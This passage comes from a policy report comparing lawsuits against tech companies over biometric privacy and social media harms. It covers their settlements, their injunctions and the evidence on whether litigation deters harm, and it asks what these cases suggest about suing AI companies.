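| **Private:** Facebook users | Face templates made without written consent | Illinois biometric act | Federal | Nearly 6 years | $650 million | Feature off by default and templates deleted; worldwide shutdown later |
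| **Private:** ACLU and other groups | Clearview's face scans | Illinois biometric act | Illinois | 2 years | No damages | Nationwide ban on most private customers; five-year Illinois ban |
| **Private:** Lemmon and other parents | Deaths of their sons | Negligent design | Federal | 2 years to the appeal ruling | None in the ruling | Snap removed the filter without an order |
| **Private:** K.G.M. | Addiction and worse mental health | Negligence | California | Under 3 years, with an appeal pending | $6 million | None ordered |
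| **School district:** Breathitt | Cost of helping students | Negligence and public nuisance | Federal | About 3 years | About $27 million | No protection from future harm in Google's agreement |
| **State:** New Mexico | Harm to children, not to the state itself | Consumer law and public nuisance | New Mexico | Under 3 years, with an appeal planned | $942 million | Time limits, warnings and hidden "likes" in one state |
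| **State:** 29 states that sued Meta | Harm to children, not to the states themselves | Consumer and children's privacy law | Federal | Under 3 years | $12 billion, or up to $17.1 billion | Night limits, age checks and an auditor |

The Clearview case is the most encouraging for advocacy groups. The ACLU and its partners sued under a statute that allowed injunctions and did not require plaintiffs to have lost money. They did not want damages, so Clearview could not end the case with money alone. The nonprofits suing the AI companies also want only an injunction, but they have no comparable statute.

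### Whether lawsuits caused the changes

The threat to Meta comes mainly from the number of similar claims. A single $6 million verdict gives it almost no reason to redesign Instagram, because it took in about $201 billion in 2025, or $6 million roughly every 16 minutes. A sceptic would say that companies treat such damages as a business cost. But if 3,000 plaintiffs each won that amount, they would receive $18 billion, more than the states' settlement. A company can reduce the threat by settling test cases before another jury awards damages.

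Regulators might also have forced the same changes eventually. Texas passed a biometric law in 2009 that only its attorney general can enforce. The office first sued under it in February 2022, targeting Meta over the same face-recognition feature. Meta paid $1.4 billion in 2024, more than twice the Illinois settlement, but it had already shut the feature down. Private enforcement therefore seems to have brought pressure years earlier, though this comparison covers only two states.

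The causes are harder to separate in the social media cases. Meta introduced restricted accounts for teenagers in September 2024, while it faced both lawsuits and a bill in Congress. James Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, credited the 2026 settlement to the evidence at trial and to pending legislation in California.

There is good evidence that successful plaintiffs provoke legislators into narrowing the right to sue. Illinois did so in 2024, within 18 months of the White Castle ruling, and some legislators wanted to go much further. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB4686*, a bill from the 2023–2024 session, would have limited a plaintiff's fixed damages to her actual loss, so someone like Alexander Rosenbach would have received nothing. A legislature that wanted a similar AI statute could avoid the problem by setting damages at one sum per person from the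 start.

### What the famous cases leave out

Kommersant (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that schools, individuals and attorneys general filed more than 10,000 suits against the four social media companies in five years. By early December 2026, the Los Angeles cases had produced one verdict. Most plaintiffs have received neither money nor a safer product. The cases that lawyers choose to try first may be unusually strong.

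Broader studies of class actions found similar results. The law firm Mayer Brown, which defends companies, followed 148 consumer and employee class actions from 2009. Four years later, none had produced a judgment for the plaintiffs on the merits. Of the cases that had ended, about a third had settled for the class, and in most of the others the plaintiff had dropped the case or a judge had dismissed it. The law professor Brian Fitzpatrick studied all 688 class settlements that he found federal judges had approved in 2006 and 2007. Even among these successful cases, only about a quarter of the settlements included an order or declaration about the defendant's conduct.

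Famous cases can also make lawsuits look less effective than they are, because companies that comply to avoid being sued rarely make the news. Sony does not sell its face-recognising robot dog in Illinois. In 2018 Google released a feature that matched users' selfies to paintings, but not in Illinois or Texas. Both companies changed what they offered without losing a case, although people elsewhere got no extra protection.

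The best evidence on whether liability improves safety comes from medicine. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (2020), a review by Michelle Mello and colleagues, includes 20 studies of patient deaths outside obstetrics. Fifteen found no link with the risk of being sued, and the other five found only limited evidence of one. These results suggest that more AI lawsuits might not make AI safer. But doctors usually have insurance that pays the damages, and their premiums often depend little on their own record. An AI company that has to pay for most of the harm itself would have a stronger reason to prevent it.
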